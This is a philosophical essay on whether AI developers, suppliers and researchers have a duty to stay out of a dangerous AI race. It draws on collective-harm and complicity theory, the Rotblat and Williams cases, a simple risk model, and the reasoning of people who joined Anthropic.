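In the first race, A already has an enormous reason to leave because of the expected deaths, so it isn't clear what the possibility of helping adds. *Valuing Unnecessary Causal Contributions* (2015), a blog post, raises a similar question about voting. Alvin Goldman had argued that every vote for the winner contributes causally to the victory, however large the majority, and that voters deserve credit for such contributions. The post accepts that unnecessary votes contribute in this sense but questions whether that matters morally.

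The doubt is particularly strong for a race in which everyone has to stop. If A, B and C must all withdraw to prevent the catastrophe, then A's withdrawal helps only when it is decisive. Treating the chance of helping as a further reason, on top of the chance of being decisive, would count the same lives twice.

To see whether helping matters in its own right, we need a race in which A could help but has no chance of being decisive. Suppose the danger comes from haste, so a lone developer would be safe but two or more would not. B and C have a binding pact to act alike. If they continue, A can't prevent the catastrophe by leaving, and if they stop, A can safely continue alone, so A's withdrawal never makes a difference. Yet it meets both of Nefsky's conditions, because the catastrophe might happen partly because too few firms withdrew, and if all three withdrew, A would be part of the reason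 that enough had done so. Most people would find it hard to see why A should give up anything to help in this way.

Fanciullo makes the same objection with a version of the desert case in which a single mechanism will release either 9,999 pints or none. Adding one's own pint seems pointless, he says, because it is useless by itself and nobody would notice it among the others. Nefsky could answer that a mechanism doesn't act, so the men can't go thirsty for lack of *acts* of giving. Fanciullo replies with 9,999 separate mechanisms, each as likely to release a pint as a human donor. He finds it implausible that there is a reason to give alongside the donors but none alongside the machines. Nefsky couldn't give that answer in the race with the pact anyway, since B and C do act.

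Nefsky's best reply is the original desert case. If no single drop affects how anybody feels, the expected effect of each pint is zero, yet it would be terrible if all ten thousand people concluded they had no reason to give, so something other than expected effects must count. This is a serious argument about harms that grow by imperceptible steps, if there are any, but a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't is not such a harm.

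The boat owners are a better example for a race, because the lake does have a threshold. When each owner is certain that the others will use the toxic paint, expected harm gives none of them a reason to choose the safe one, and the lake dies. They seem to have done something wrong. But the three could have talked to one another, and each could have offered to buy the safe paint if one other owner did the same. It is more natural to criticise them for not trying this than for their choice of paint once it could make no difference. Hindriks says something similar about his hikers.

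Nefsky's conditions also don't depend on how likely others are to hold back, so a one-in-a-million chance satisfies them as fully as an even chance. Saying how much A should sacrifice would require considering that probability and what is at stake, which brings back something very like expected harm. Asker objects that helping fails the standard Nefsky applied to expected utility, because the reason to help isn't weighty enough across all the relevant cases either.

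For a small race with an all-or-nothing catastrophe, then, the possibility of helping adds little to the reasons that expected harm already gives. It does correct the common mistake of treating "my leaving won't be enough" as an excuse to stay. If leaving alone isn't enough, that shows only that others would have to leave too, and the excuse fails if they might.

### Millions of emitters and a handful of firms

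Nefsky argues that the duty to limit emissions is an imperfect duty based on helping. Leaving the car at home makes some progress towards a less damaged climate, but so little depends on any one trip that the duty needn't apply every time. Similarly, she holds that if a large shift to fair-trade coffee would greatly reduce the exploitation of farmers, but one cup changes nothing, then it is permissible to drink ordinary coffee occasionally but not daily.

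Such a duty can still be demanding. It might allow people to buy factory-farmed meat only very rarely. Nefsky notices that many vegetarians who would never buy meat are comfortable flying for pleasure. She suspects this is because buying a chicken doesn't *feel* like it makes no difference. She leaves open whether the duty about meat is perfect after all, perhaps because a different moral consideration applies.

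An imperfect duty works for emissions because individual choices average out across many people. If everyone who drives for pleasure gives up nine such trips in ten, emissions from those trips fall by about nine-tenths, whichever trips people keep. But in a race that all three firms must leave, if each may choose when to hold back, one firm's decision to continue leaves the whole 72% in place. Kahn suggests that her duty could exempt people with strong reasons to act, as a ban on diesel cars in a city centre might exempt drivers with disabilities. Exempting even one firm in this race would defeat the purpose. An occasional drive also has no obvious equivalent when a single system might kill everyone.

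The probabilities differ as well, because A's withdrawal in the first race has a one-in-ten chance of removing the entire risk. Nefsky's argument better fits someone whose part in the race is small and often repeated, such as a supplier of one component among thousands. For a firm deciding whether to build the dangerous system itself, any duty to hold back would be a perfect duty.

However, a perfect duty needn't be strict. In Nefsky's sense, a duty is perfect if breaking it is wrong on every occasion unless there is a weighty enough reason to break it. The duty to vote in a particular election might be perfect, but a voter may stay at home to look after a sick child. A strict duty has to be strong enough that ordinary benefits never outweigh it. In the first race, the expected deaths make the duty that strong, so A couldn't justify staying in the race for its profits.

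In the second race, the reason to help disappears once B and C are certain to continue, and Kahn's duty of restraint lapses with it. The security account still gives A a reason to hold back, but one of unknown strength. A duty on this basis would bind A only while its rivals were undecided about continuing.

Nefsky doesn't claim that helping can explain everything people owe in closed cases. She treats the reasons someone might have not to be a cause of an inevitable harm, or not to associate himself with it, as a separate problem, and gives Williams's chemist George as an example. If A must stay out of a race that B and C will certainly finish, the duty has to come from A's own part in the wrong or from the risk that its project imposes on people.

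## Participation and complicity

If firm A's rivals are certain to finish the race, A can't prevent the catastrophe by leaving, but it might still have a duty not to take part. A getaway driver is responsible for helping to rob a bank even if another driver was waiting for the job. This is complicity, which means that someone is responsible for a wrong because they knowingly took part in it or assisted it. If complicity is objectionable regardless of whether it changes the outcome, A could have a duty to stay out of the race even if that wouldn't save anyone.

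### The bombing of Dresden

About 8,000 airmen took part in the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, which started a firestorm. The raid would still have destroyed the city if any one of them had been missing, so each airman could truthfully say that he made no difference. The blog post *Christopher Kutz on Complicity* says this defence rests on two common-sense assumptions, that people are accountable only for harms they made a difference to and only for harms they could control. The post suggests that groups whose members can all defend themselves in this way probably cause most of the world's evils.

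In *Complicitous Accountability*, a chapter of his book *Complicity*, Kutz (2000) rejects this defence. He regards the raid as inhumane and strategically worthless, and holds every airman accountable for the firestorm because each intentionally took part in causing it. In *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, Pauer-Studer explains that on this view people can be accountable for a collective wrong regardless of their causal contribution to it.

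A participatory intention connects the airman to the firestorm. This is an intention to do one's part in a collective project. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, illustrates the idea with a sandcastle. A child who fills a bucket with water for the group to mix with sand is helping to build the castle, but a child who fills it to pour over a friend's head is not. Unlike some philosophers, Kutz doesn't require participants to know about one another or respond to one another's moves, though they must have roughly the same project in mind. The intention can also be implicit in what people do, even if they never think about it.

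It isn't always clear who belongs to the group. In an example from Kutz's *Complicity* (2000), two partners planning a bank robbery recruit a driver who knows only that they plan some kind of robbery. They buy a shotgun from a dealer who neglects to check the buyer's police record. During the robbery, a guard dies. The dealer's carelessness made the robbery possible, but he never intended to take part in one.

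People who take part become what Kutz calls inclusive authors of the result, which means they can say "we did it". They haven't necessarily done anything wrong. Suppose two friends go on a picnic, and one spreads the blanket over a flower bed while the other is fetching drinks from the car. The friend at the car is not at fault, but Kutz thinks he still owes the gardener some response, such as an apology, because the picnic was his too.

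A duty to stay out of a race requires more than this, and Nefsky suggests how a defender of Kutz might supply what is missing. The friend at the car had no reason to expect any damage, but someone who joins a project she expects to cause harm could have refused to become one of its authors. Nefsky thinks readers will disagree about whether this is enough. If the harm will happen anyway, perhaps a person who joins is answerable for the harm even though joining isn't wrong.

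She also doubts that everyone who contributes has the required intention. Suppose one of the thousand torturers is paid fifty dollars to turn the dial and decides to do it only after learning that it makes no difference. This torturer probably intends only to earn fifty dollars without harming anyone. An engineer who joins an AI company for the salary, because somebody else would take the job if she didn't, might say the same. But the engineer's code goes into the model, whereas one notch on the dial seems to do nothing for the torture. The engineer also can't do her job without coordinating with colleagues building the same system, so she is doing her part in an ordinary sense even if she would be easy to replace. Kutz's account therefore works well for people inside a single company.

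### Whether rivals act together

The idea of participating in a joint project applies less well between companies, because a developer doesn't need its rivals to take part. The companies are trying to beat each other, but competitors can still share a project. Two football teams want to defeat each other, but they also intend to play a match together, and neither could play it alone. If developers B and C went bankrupt, however, A would be delighted and would go on building its system. By contrast, in the examples of shared activity in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, such as people painting a house or a team executing a pass play, each participant wants the others to do their part.

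Developers might satisfy Kutz's minimal conditions if they saw themselves as contributing to a common effort to create AGI. But a company in a race counts a rival's success as a defeat, which it wouldn't do if it had that shared aim. Describing the race this way also has the odd result that an idealistic company would be complicit in its rivals' conduct but a company that cared only about money would not.

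Rivals sometimes act together, for instance if they lobby jointly against a law that would slow them all. Without an agreement to act together, the race is closer to what Kutz calls an unstructured collective harm, such as pollution from cars, which drivers collectively cause without any common project.

Lawson (2013), in *Individual complicity in collective wrongdoing*, argues that Kutz's principle should cover people who participate knowingly as well as those who participate intentionally. Companies in a race know about one another, but applying the wider principle still requires an account of what they are all participating in. Lawford-Smith, in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, raises a related problem about consumers who buy sweatshop goods. If one of them said that "we should stop exploiting the poor", another could fairly reply "what 'we'?" Lawford-Smith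 thinks a group has obligations only if it controls what it does, usually through a decision-making procedure. Three competing companies have no such procedure either, though they could set one up far more easily than the world's shoppers.

### Participation without intention

Wieland and van Oeveren (2020), in *Participation and Superfluity*, offer an account for contributions whose effects are negligible. It doesn't depend on what anyone intends. They borrow Kagan's distinction between the outcome that matters morally and the "underlying dimension", the quantity to which people directly add. In Parfit's desert case, the outcome is the men's thirst and the underlying dimension is the water in the cart. Their account has two parts:

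- People participate in a group that causes an outcome if they add to the underlying dimension and the outcome comes about because enough others do too.
- People have a reason to participate in groups that benefit others, and a reason not to participate in groups that harm others.

In a race, the underlying dimension might be the total effort going into dangerous systems. A company that added to that effort would be participating in the harm even if it detested its rivals and its own contribution made no difference to the outcome.

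Nefsky replies with a case in which three walkers find two starving hikers near a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One walker has a five-dollar bill, another has a ten, and the third has only a quarter. The quarter wouldn't buy any more food, since $15 and $15.25 both buy three bars. But adding it would make its owner a participant in feeding the hikers, so on Wieland and van Oeveren's account she has a moral reason to put it in. Nefsky thinks she clearly has no such reason.

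In another example, two villains open the locks on a canal to drown a man who can't swim. A bystander gets into the water to rescue him, which raises the level by an amount too small to affect the drowning man. On this account, the rescuer is participating in the drowning. Nefsky concludes that adding to a total seems morally significant only when we implicitly assume that it might influence the outcome. She argues that a solution therefore needs an instrumental core, meaning a reason that concerns the act's possible influence, on which considerations such as participation can then build.

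Her other objection is that the reason Wieland and van Oeveren describe is too easy to satisfy. If a whole pint does no good in the desert, people could participate in the rescue just as well by adding one drop and drinking the rest. This is less of a problem for harmful projects, because the only way to avoid participating is to add nothing, and if everyone added nothing, there would be no harm. But a company would have as much reason to avoid a small contribution as a huge one, so a company that was going to contribute something anyway would have no reason of this kind to contribute less.

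Wieland's *Participation and Degrees* (2022) revises the account to exclude groups that are "merely" possible, such as a few party guests in a large room who would have spread a virus only if many more people had come. On the revised account, the reason not to participate gets stronger as the harm becomes more likely, and is strongest when the harm is inevitable. Nefsky thinks this is backwards for harms that people could still prevent. She allows that it might suit inevitable harms, which she treats as a separate problem.

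Firm A faces that separate problem when B and C are certain to continue, so Nefsky's argument doesn't rule out a duty based on participation in such a race. She thinks the last of the thousand torturers has at least some reason not to turn the dial, even if the victim's agony is inevitable. Her examples show that adding to a total isn't enough to create such a duty. But a company whose system could kill everyone on its own is much more like the second of two shooters than a swimmer in a canal.

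### Fairness to those who hold back

Another explanation of what is wrong with joining a race is that it's unfair. Nefsky's earlier paper discusses a version of this idea from the philosopher Garrett Cullity, who argues that when people together ought to prevent a harm, it is unfair for some of them to leave the work to others. Glover had already dismissed such arguments. He pointed out that if two of the eight people pushing a car stop, the other six have to push harder, but when someone doesn't vote, the other voters don't have to do any more. Nefsky thinks Glover misses the point, because people who keep their water while others give theirs away enjoy a drink that the others have given up, and don't do their share.

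Her own objection is that a useless contribution isn't a share of the work. She imagines a man called Small, who has the muscles of a two-year-old. However hard he pushes, the car goes no faster and the others' job gets no easier. Fairness might require Small to do something useful if he can, but it would be strange for it to require him to push. The alternative demand, that nobody keep water that others have given up, has nothing to do with the men's thirst, because pouring the water on the ground would satisfy it just as well.

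Fairness has a further limit in a race, because Cullity accepts that refusing to cooperate takes advantage of nobody until some people have started cooperating. If A, B and C are all racing, none of them is treating the others unfairly. A fourth company that has stayed out can complain that the others are profiting from its restraint. But the people whose lives are at risk have a much more serious complaint, and they would have it even if no company had held back.

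### Measuring complicity

Most people would consider an AI company's chief executive more complicit than its cleaner. Chiara Lepora, of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, and the philosopher Robert Goodin have analysed such differences in detail. Their summary of their book, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to someone else's wrong. People who commit a wrong together are co-principals, and each bears full responsibility for it. Someone who only pardons a wrong afterwards may contribute nothing to it, and so not be complicit.

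Lepora and Goodin (2013), in *On Complicity and Compromise*, make an accomplice's blame depend on four factors:

- how bad the principal's wrong is
- how far the accomplice is responsible for contributing
- how much the contribution did, or might have done, towards the wrong
- how far the accomplice shares the wrongdoer's purposes

*Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a web article about the book, gives their formula as

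blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

Responsibility depends on whether the accomplice acted voluntarily, knew he was contributing and knew the act he was assisting was wrong. A bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint scores zero for responsibility, so he bears no blame. An accomplice who shares none of the wrongdoer's purposes can still be to blame under the first half of the formula.

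Nobody can measure these quantities, and the formula has odd results if taken literally. Badness doesn't multiply the last term, so sharing a shoplifter's purposes would add as much blame as sharing a mass murderer's. But the first term shows why a small contribution can matter in a dangerous race. Suppose a wrong is a thousand times worse than a burglary. By that term, someone who makes a hundredth of a full contribution to the wrong deserves ten times as much blame as someone who contributes fully to the burglary.

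### Four contributors to a race

Suppose that a race exposes everyone to a serious risk that the developers can't justify to them, and that everybody involved knows this and acts voluntarily. Badness and responsibility are then high for all contributors, who differ mainly in what they contribute and what they want.

| Contributor | Contribution | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Commits the wrong itself | To win |
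| Follower | Commits a similar wrong, and may overtake the leader | To win in the leader's place |
| Chip supplier | Essential if no other company makes comparable chips, but indirect | To sell chips, whoever wins |
| Safety researcher on a developer's staff | May reduce the risk, but may also help the company release sooner | To make the system safe |

The leading developer is a principal rather than an accomplice, because it decides to build the system and exposes people to the risk. The follower is likewise the principal in its own project. Either could also be complicit in the other's project, for instance by selling it a training method.

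On Lepora and Goodin's account, the follower can contribute to a catastrophe caused by the leader's system, even if its own system did nothing, because they count contributions that might have been essential but weren't. An essential contribution is one that the wrong requires in every "suitably nearby" possible world, such as smuggling a rifle past security for an assassin. A potentially essential contribution is necessary on some but not all of the paths by which the wrong might occur. A back-up assassin makes such a contribution even if his partner's shot kills the target, because the plot would have depended on him if his partner had missed.

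The follower resembles the back-up assassin, except that it has no agreement with the leader. Its unused system didn't cause the catastrophe under the NESS test, but Lepora and Goodin's test still lets us count what that system might have done. It is hard, however, to decide how much weight to give unlikely paths. If every conceivable path counts fully, a follower with almost no chance of mattering is as deeply involved as one close behind the leader. If paths count in proportion to their probability, the test becomes very similar to a calculation of expected harm.

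The chip supplier may contribute more than any single developer. If A withdrew, B and C would carry on, but if all three depend on one supplier, its refusal to sell could stop the race. On Lepora and Goodin's account, the supplier's greater distance from the harm counts in its favour, but it can't easily take back chips it has delivered, which counts against it. On Kutz's account, a supplier that only wants to sell chips might not be participating. That seems too lenient, because this supplier knows what its customers are building, whereas the gun dealer in Kutz's example failed to find out about his customer.

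The safety researcher is harder to classify. She makes the wrong less serious if she finds a dangerous flaw and the company fixes it, but she contributes to the wrong if her tests mainly reassure regulators and speed up the release. *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* contrasts someone who improves a facial recognition algorithm with consultants who customise and install a tracking system for an oppressive regime. The algorithm's developer contributes to the later harm, but the consultants are co-principals. A safety researcher who prepares a particular model for sale is closer to the consultants than one who publishes a general method for testing models.

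Pauer-Studer suggests that people can also be complicit because their professional role depends on their organisation's principles. A researcher whose job is to apply the company's rules about how much danger is acceptable is involved in those rules, even if she would have written stricter ones. Silence can also count as a contribution. If her managers release a model because they know she won't report a failed test, her silence has encouraged them.

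Resigning doesn't erase what someone has already contributed. A person who helps plan a robbery and then backs out is a co-principal in the conspiracy and an accomplice in the robbery. An engineer who helps plan a dangerous model and resigns before the company builds it is in a similar position.

### Whether complicity can breach a strict duty

Lepora and Goodin think that complicity is sometimes the right choice on balance. For example, an aid agency may have to supply a warlord to feed people who would otherwise starve. They think the agency should admit that it is contributing to an evil and say that letting people starve would be worse, rather than cite its pure intentions to deny doing wrong.

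The reason against complicity is therefore pro tanto. This is a smaller concession than it appears, since even a strict duty can give way in a famine. Whether *ordinary* benefits can outweigh the reason depends on the four factors. If a supplier's chips are essential to a project that endangers everyone, no normal profit could justify selling them. A decent wage probably does justify the cleaner's contribution, which is very slight and easy to replace.

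Complicity can thus ground a strict duty for people who knowingly make a large contribution to a grave enough wrong, but not for everyone who contributes. It hardly matters for the developers, because any strict duty they have comes from what they do as principals. The safety researcher can offer a weightier justification than her salary, because she hopes to reduce the risk she may be contributing to. Complicity gives her a reason to abstain, but a real improvement in everyone's chances of survival could outweigh it.

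### Clean hands

The usual objection is that people who worry about complicity care more about keeping their own hands clean than about the victims. If a supplier refuses to sell chips and a competitor sells them instead, nobody is any safer. Nefsky makes a similar point about Kutz's account. A torturer might not want to be answerable for the victim's pain, but that reason concerns how turning the dial would affect the torturer, which seems the wrong sort of reason not to torture someone.

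A defender can reply that contributors owe the duty to their victims. If one of Parfit's two shooters puts down his gun because he has no right to kill the man, he is thinking about the man and not about his own moral record, even though he can't save him. Accountability in Kutz's sense also concerns other people, because it is about the response participants owe to those they have harmed. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, nobody would be left to receive an apology or compensation. A company that took its accountability seriously would therefore have to answer to people beforehand, by telling them about the risk and giving them a say in whether to take it.

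This reply is convincing as long as refusing to take part leaves the victims no worse off. Suppose instead that a safety researcher could halve the risk from a system that the company will release with or without her, and that nobody else could do the work. If she turned down the job to avoid taking part, the people at risk could fairly say that she had put her own innocence ahead of their lives. Lepora and Goodin's view is more plausible here. If she took the job, she would contribute to something wrong and ought to admit it, but she might still be right to take it.

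## Joining because someone worse would take the place

The safety researcher who could halve the risk claims that turning down the job would make things worse, not that it would change nothing. People say "someone else would do it" to make either claim, but the two need different evidence. A scientist who says that someone else would do the work *anyway* needs only a replacement as capable as himself, whereas one who says that someone else would do it *worse* has to show that his replacement would do more harm than he will. If the second scientist has misjudged himself or his replacement, he can't defend himself by saying that it didn't matter who took the job, because he took it on the grounds that it did.

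### George and the keener chemist

Venkatesh uses the chemist George as an example of someone whose choice makes no expected difference, but George's choice does make a difference in Bernard Williams's original case, from *Utilitarianism For and Against* (1973). George has just finished his doctorate, his health is poor, and his wife has to work to support the family, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George objects to such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he knows that the job would otherwise go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably push the research along faster. He wants George to take the job partly because this worries him.

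Williams says that a utilitarian must find it obvious that George should accept the job, and he thinks this answer is wrong. He objects to negative responsibility, the idea that a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself. Under this idea, if George refuses, he is responsible for the other chemist's zeal as though it were his own, so what he must do with his life depends on a stranger's ambitions. Williams thinks it absurd to expect a man to drop the convictions on which he has built his life whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would lead to the best outcome, and he calls this an attack on the man's integrity.

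But integrity is a poor basis for a strict duty, because what it requires depends on the commitments a person happens to have. A chemist who didn't mind chemical weapons could take the job without losing integrity. Someone who had devoted her life to making AI safe could even cite integrity as a reason to join a developer. A duty owed to the people the weapons might kill would bind the indifferent chemist as much as George.

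Williams reaches a different verdict on Jim, the traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right about that case, but only sketches why. He suggests it may matter that Jim's captives are real people standing in front of him rather than hypothetical victims. It seems at least as important that the captives are begging Jim to accept, and that if he picks his victim at random, he lowers each captive's chance of dying from certainty to one in twenty. George can't offer anybody a comparable benefit. He would slow the research by an unknown amount while also spending years advancing it, and nobody at risk has asked him to.

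Talanker (2021), in *George the Chemist*, considers whether George could take the job to sabotage the research. That would be a different case, because a saboteur isn't helping to develop the weapons. George would have to justify deceiving his employer, but that is probably easier than justifying a career in chemical warfare on the ground that he would do the work badly.

### When the reason for joining lapses

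The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat worked on the atomic bomb because he was afraid of who else might build one. The Independent quotes him recalling that he had feared somebody would put the idea into practice, and that "the thought that I would do it did not occur". According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Manhattan Project Spotlight*, he gradually came to reason that if Hitler was going to have such a weapon, his enemies needed one to deter him from using it, and by November 1939 his fear of a German bomb outweighed his doubts. Rotblat moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, early in 1944.

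His reason for being there soon weakened. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year it became clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

Other scientists had also joined because of Germany, and Rotblat wondered why they stayed. The most common reason they gave was curiosity about whether the theory worked, and they thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some were willing to delay the debate further because they accepted that the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan. Others agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat adds that the scientists with such concerns were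 a minority, and that most were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

The project finished the bomb without Rotblat, and he doesn't suggest he expected to stop it. He seems to have thought he was normally required to stay out, and that the German threat had suspended this requirement, so he needed no further reason to leave once the threat was gone. His colleagues treated working on the bomb as normal and looked for a strong enough reason to stop. Anyone who accepts a strict duty to stay out has to reason as Rotblat did. But he didn't think he was immune to the pressure to join, and he wrote forty years later that he couldn't guarantee he would behave differently in a similar situation.

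### Weapons that outlast their purpose

The Australian philosopher John Forge draws a harsher lesson from the atomic bomb. In *Debate on the Ethics of Developing AI for Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Galliott and Forge 2021), he argues that it is always wrong to design weapons. He holds that harming people, or providing new means of harming them, is wrong unless it prevents at least as much harm. Manufacturing weapons can pass this test, and Forge thinks the Soviet factories that built tanks to fight the German invasion were clearly justified. But people the designer never meets can copy a design for decades. Soviet forces used the same type of tank against the East German uprising of 1953, and Nazi death squads carried a carbine that Paul Mauser had designed in 1898. Forge doesn't hold Mauser responsible for the squads' massacres, but he thinks Mauser did wrong by providing a means to kill.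 In a review of one of Forge's books, Leveringhaus reports Forge's view that weapons research is neither permissible nor excusable.

Forge's opponent in the debate, Jai Galliott, thinks responsible companies should take part because they are well placed to foresee dangers and build in limits, such as software that calls off a strike when it detects a Red Cross symbol. If they stay out, he says, "a less reputable manufacturer" may do the work, and correcting the results afterwards would be costly. This is a reasonable reply to Forge if the responsible company's design replaces the other one, since some design will then have an unpredictable future whatever the company does. But if both companies go ahead, the responsible company has added a second design with an unpredictable future.

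An arms exporter can use the same excuse. Suppose a government wants rifles to use against protesters, and the exporter says that another country would sell them if it didn't. By Forge's test, this doesn't justify the sale, because the sale prevents no harm. The exporter would have to show that its rifles displaced something deadlier, or that it set conditions on their use that the buyer would obey and the other seller wouldn't have set. If it were arming a country against invasion, it could point to the harm it was helping to prevent, without mentioning other sellers.

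### What a lesser-evil justification requires

People who offer a lesser-evil justification admit that they are doing something that would normally be wrong, and argue that it prevents something much worse. The cases of Jim, George and Rotblat suggest four conditions:

1. Somebody who is able and willing to cause the greater harm will otherwise do so.
2. The act prevents all or much of that harm.
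3. No less harmful act would work as well.
4. The harm prevented exceeds the harm done by a wide enough margin to allow for mistakes.

Jim meets all four conditions. The soldiers are ready to fire, the captain has offered the exchange, any resistance would get everyone killed, and one person will die instead of twenty. George meets the first condition, since his rival is ready to take the job, but he can't show that slowing the research would prevent much harm. Rotblat had good reason to think he met the first condition when he joined, but he later concluded that his fear of the Germans being first had been groundless.

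If the conditions hold, the justification lifts the duty. Jim is in an extreme emergency, so he may shoot, and other people may help him. He might still owe something to the dead man's family, as Kutz's picnicker owes something to the gardener. Someone who reasonably but mistakenly believes that the conditions hold still has the duty, but he is not to blame for breaching it. Rotblat's work on the bomb before late 1944 may have been a blameless breach.

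The difference between lifting a duty and excusing a breach of it matters most to outsiders. They have no reason to keep an AI company out of the race if it has a real lesser-evil justification, but they ought to stop it if it has only an excuse, however sincere its founders are. So a legislature with good evidence that a company is no safer than its rivals can restrict it without showing that anyone acted in bad faith. A company that has only an excuse also loses that excuse once it learns the facts.

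### How much more careful an entrant must be

The model of three developers shows what it would take for a company to meet the second condition. The first two developers pose a total risk of 86.4%. Suppose that a third joins with the same 80% chance of success, but a 30% chance of making its system safe, against its rivals' 10%. At least one of them succeeds 99.2% of the time, and each is equally likely to be first, so the total risk becomes

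(99.2% / 3) × (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.7) = 82.7%

Entry lowers the risk by about 3.7 percentage points, which saves roughly 300 million lives in expectation.

An entrant facing these two rivals breaks even if it has about a 19% chance of making its system safe. This is nearly twice their chance, because its entry also makes it more likely that *somebody* succeeds in building a system. The table gives the break-even chance for other races, assuming that every rival has a 10% chance of making its system safe and that the entrant is as likely as each rival to build one.

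| Each developer's chance of success | One rival | Two rivals | Three rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 48.6% | 34% |
| 80% | 40% | 18.7% | 12.3% |
| 99% | 11.8% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

If there are no rivals, any entrant adds to the risk unless its system is certain to be safe. The case for joining gets easier to make as the race becomes more crowded and success more likely, until almost any safety advantage is enough. A company that exaggerates how close its rivals are to succeeding therefore also exaggerates the good it would do by joining.

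The calculation also assumes that the careful developer is as fast as the others. If its precautions slowed it so much that it finished first only when both rivals failed, it would never displace a more dangerous system, and its entry would raise the total risk by about 2.2 points. A company can't lower the risk in this way unless it is both safer than its rivals and fast enough to beat them, and hurrying to keep up may erase the safety advantage that justified its entry.

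### Two people who joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who spent years studying AI risk at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, moved to Anthropic in late 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He explained his decision publicly and conceded much to people who think he shouldn't have gone. He puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and believes that Anthropic itself might well play an important part in the disaster. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, given what anyone now knows about safety. The only justification he finds viable is that others might build it anyway, and he would prefer an enforceable global agreement not to build it until the science is far better.

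Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can share safety research, set an example for the industry and support regulation. He is less sure of this than he would like, but his decision to join doesn't depend on it. He accepts that working for a harmful organisation is usually harmful, because employees tend to amplify whatever it does, but he thinks a particular job can be an exception. For example, he believes that people he knows are right to work on AI safety inside organisations he considers more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm.

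Carlsmith is right to separate the employee's effect from the institution's. An employee might reduce the danger from a company that ought not to exist. And even if Anthropic makes the race safer overall, an engineer there who only speeds up its most dangerous work can't take credit for that. But the separation doesn't help a company's founders. They started the project, so they can't say, as an employee can, that it would go ahead without them, and they have to defend the effect of the whole company.

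Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and also joined Anthropic in 2025, defends the company's place in the race more directly. In an interview with Robert Wiblin that July, he rejected the idea that AI companies are trapped in a race they would all like to leave. He thinks too many of them don't believe in the dangers or don't care, and that they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew and would find it easier to hire people who want to win. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the industry, he expects AI progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown in itself but thinks the overall result would be worse. He compares the situation to being surrounded by tigers in the wilderness, where trying to kill them wouldn't betray anyone's cooperation.

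Karnofsky describes three ways for a leading company to reduce the risk:

- It can develop safety measures cheap enough for its competitors to copy.
- It can gain recruits and other advantages from a reputation for responsibility, so that others have to compete on safety.
- It can study its own powerful models and tell the world what it finds.

These would work by making the other developers safer as well. In the model, a third developer that began no safer than the others would break even by raising everyone's chance of making a safe system, including its own, from 10% to about 12.9%.

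Karnofsky's favourite precedent is a campaign that Open Philanthropy funded to persuade food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. The companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap and the protests were embarrassing. He concludes that modest, affordable measures can achieve more than holding out for regulation, though he also thinks that only government policy could make the risk from AI really low. The precedent is less helpful on whether to join the race, because the campaigners worked from outside the egg industry. A better argument for being inside a leading AI company is that some safety research needs access to the most powerful models, though this doesn't by itself show that the world needs another such company.

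Karnofsky discloses a conflict of interest, which is that he is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. He says that nobody would see him as neutral wherever he worked, and that this makes Anthropic a better choice for him than for many others, because a non-profit's main advantage is its independence.

### The objection from people at risk

Critics of Anthropic have replied that if a company says its system is less likely than a rival's to kill you, you may still object to the company building it. One critic argued that when several people are planning to murder a man, it is still wrong for someone else to attempt it by a method that is slightly less likely to work. A defender answered that AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, and compared them to a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient with a deadly illness. The critic pointed out that it would be wrong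 for a surgeon to do this without the patient's consent.

The comparison with murder is unfair to an entrant that lowers the risk, because another would-be murderer makes the man less safe. But the model shows why people might still object. The 30% developer has a 23.1% chance of being the one that kills everyone. In most of those cases, a rival would have done the same if it had stayed out, but there is about a 4.3% chance that it kills everyone when they would otherwise have survived. There is also about an 8.1% chance that its safe system prevents a rival from killing everyone. A person who trusted these figures would have reason to prefer that it joined, but she would be accepting a real chance that its decision to join would kill her.

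Surgeons ask permission for that sort of exchange. They operate without permission in an emergency when they can't ask, such as when the patient is unconscious. But AI companies can tell the public what they are doing and how dangerous they think it is. The same critic would judge a company less harshly if it announced that it might be building a doomsday machine and lobbied hard for governments to shut down its whole industry.

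This demand is a good test of a lesser-evil justification, because the third condition requires the company to look for a less harmful alternative. A company that is racing only because others won't stop should want a law that stops them all, itself included. If it works against such a law, it presumably has some other reason to race. An honest appeal to governments would give the people at risk a better chance to refuse, though it wouldn't amount to everyone's consent.

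### Judging oneself the careful one

William Saunders, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, describes racing in *Principles for the AGI Race* as doing something that would otherwise be bad in the belief that the world is better off if you win. He thinks that people who have spent years building a system and making it safe can't be trusted to think critically about its dangers, and that those with a great deal of money or power at stake shouldn't make the decision alone.

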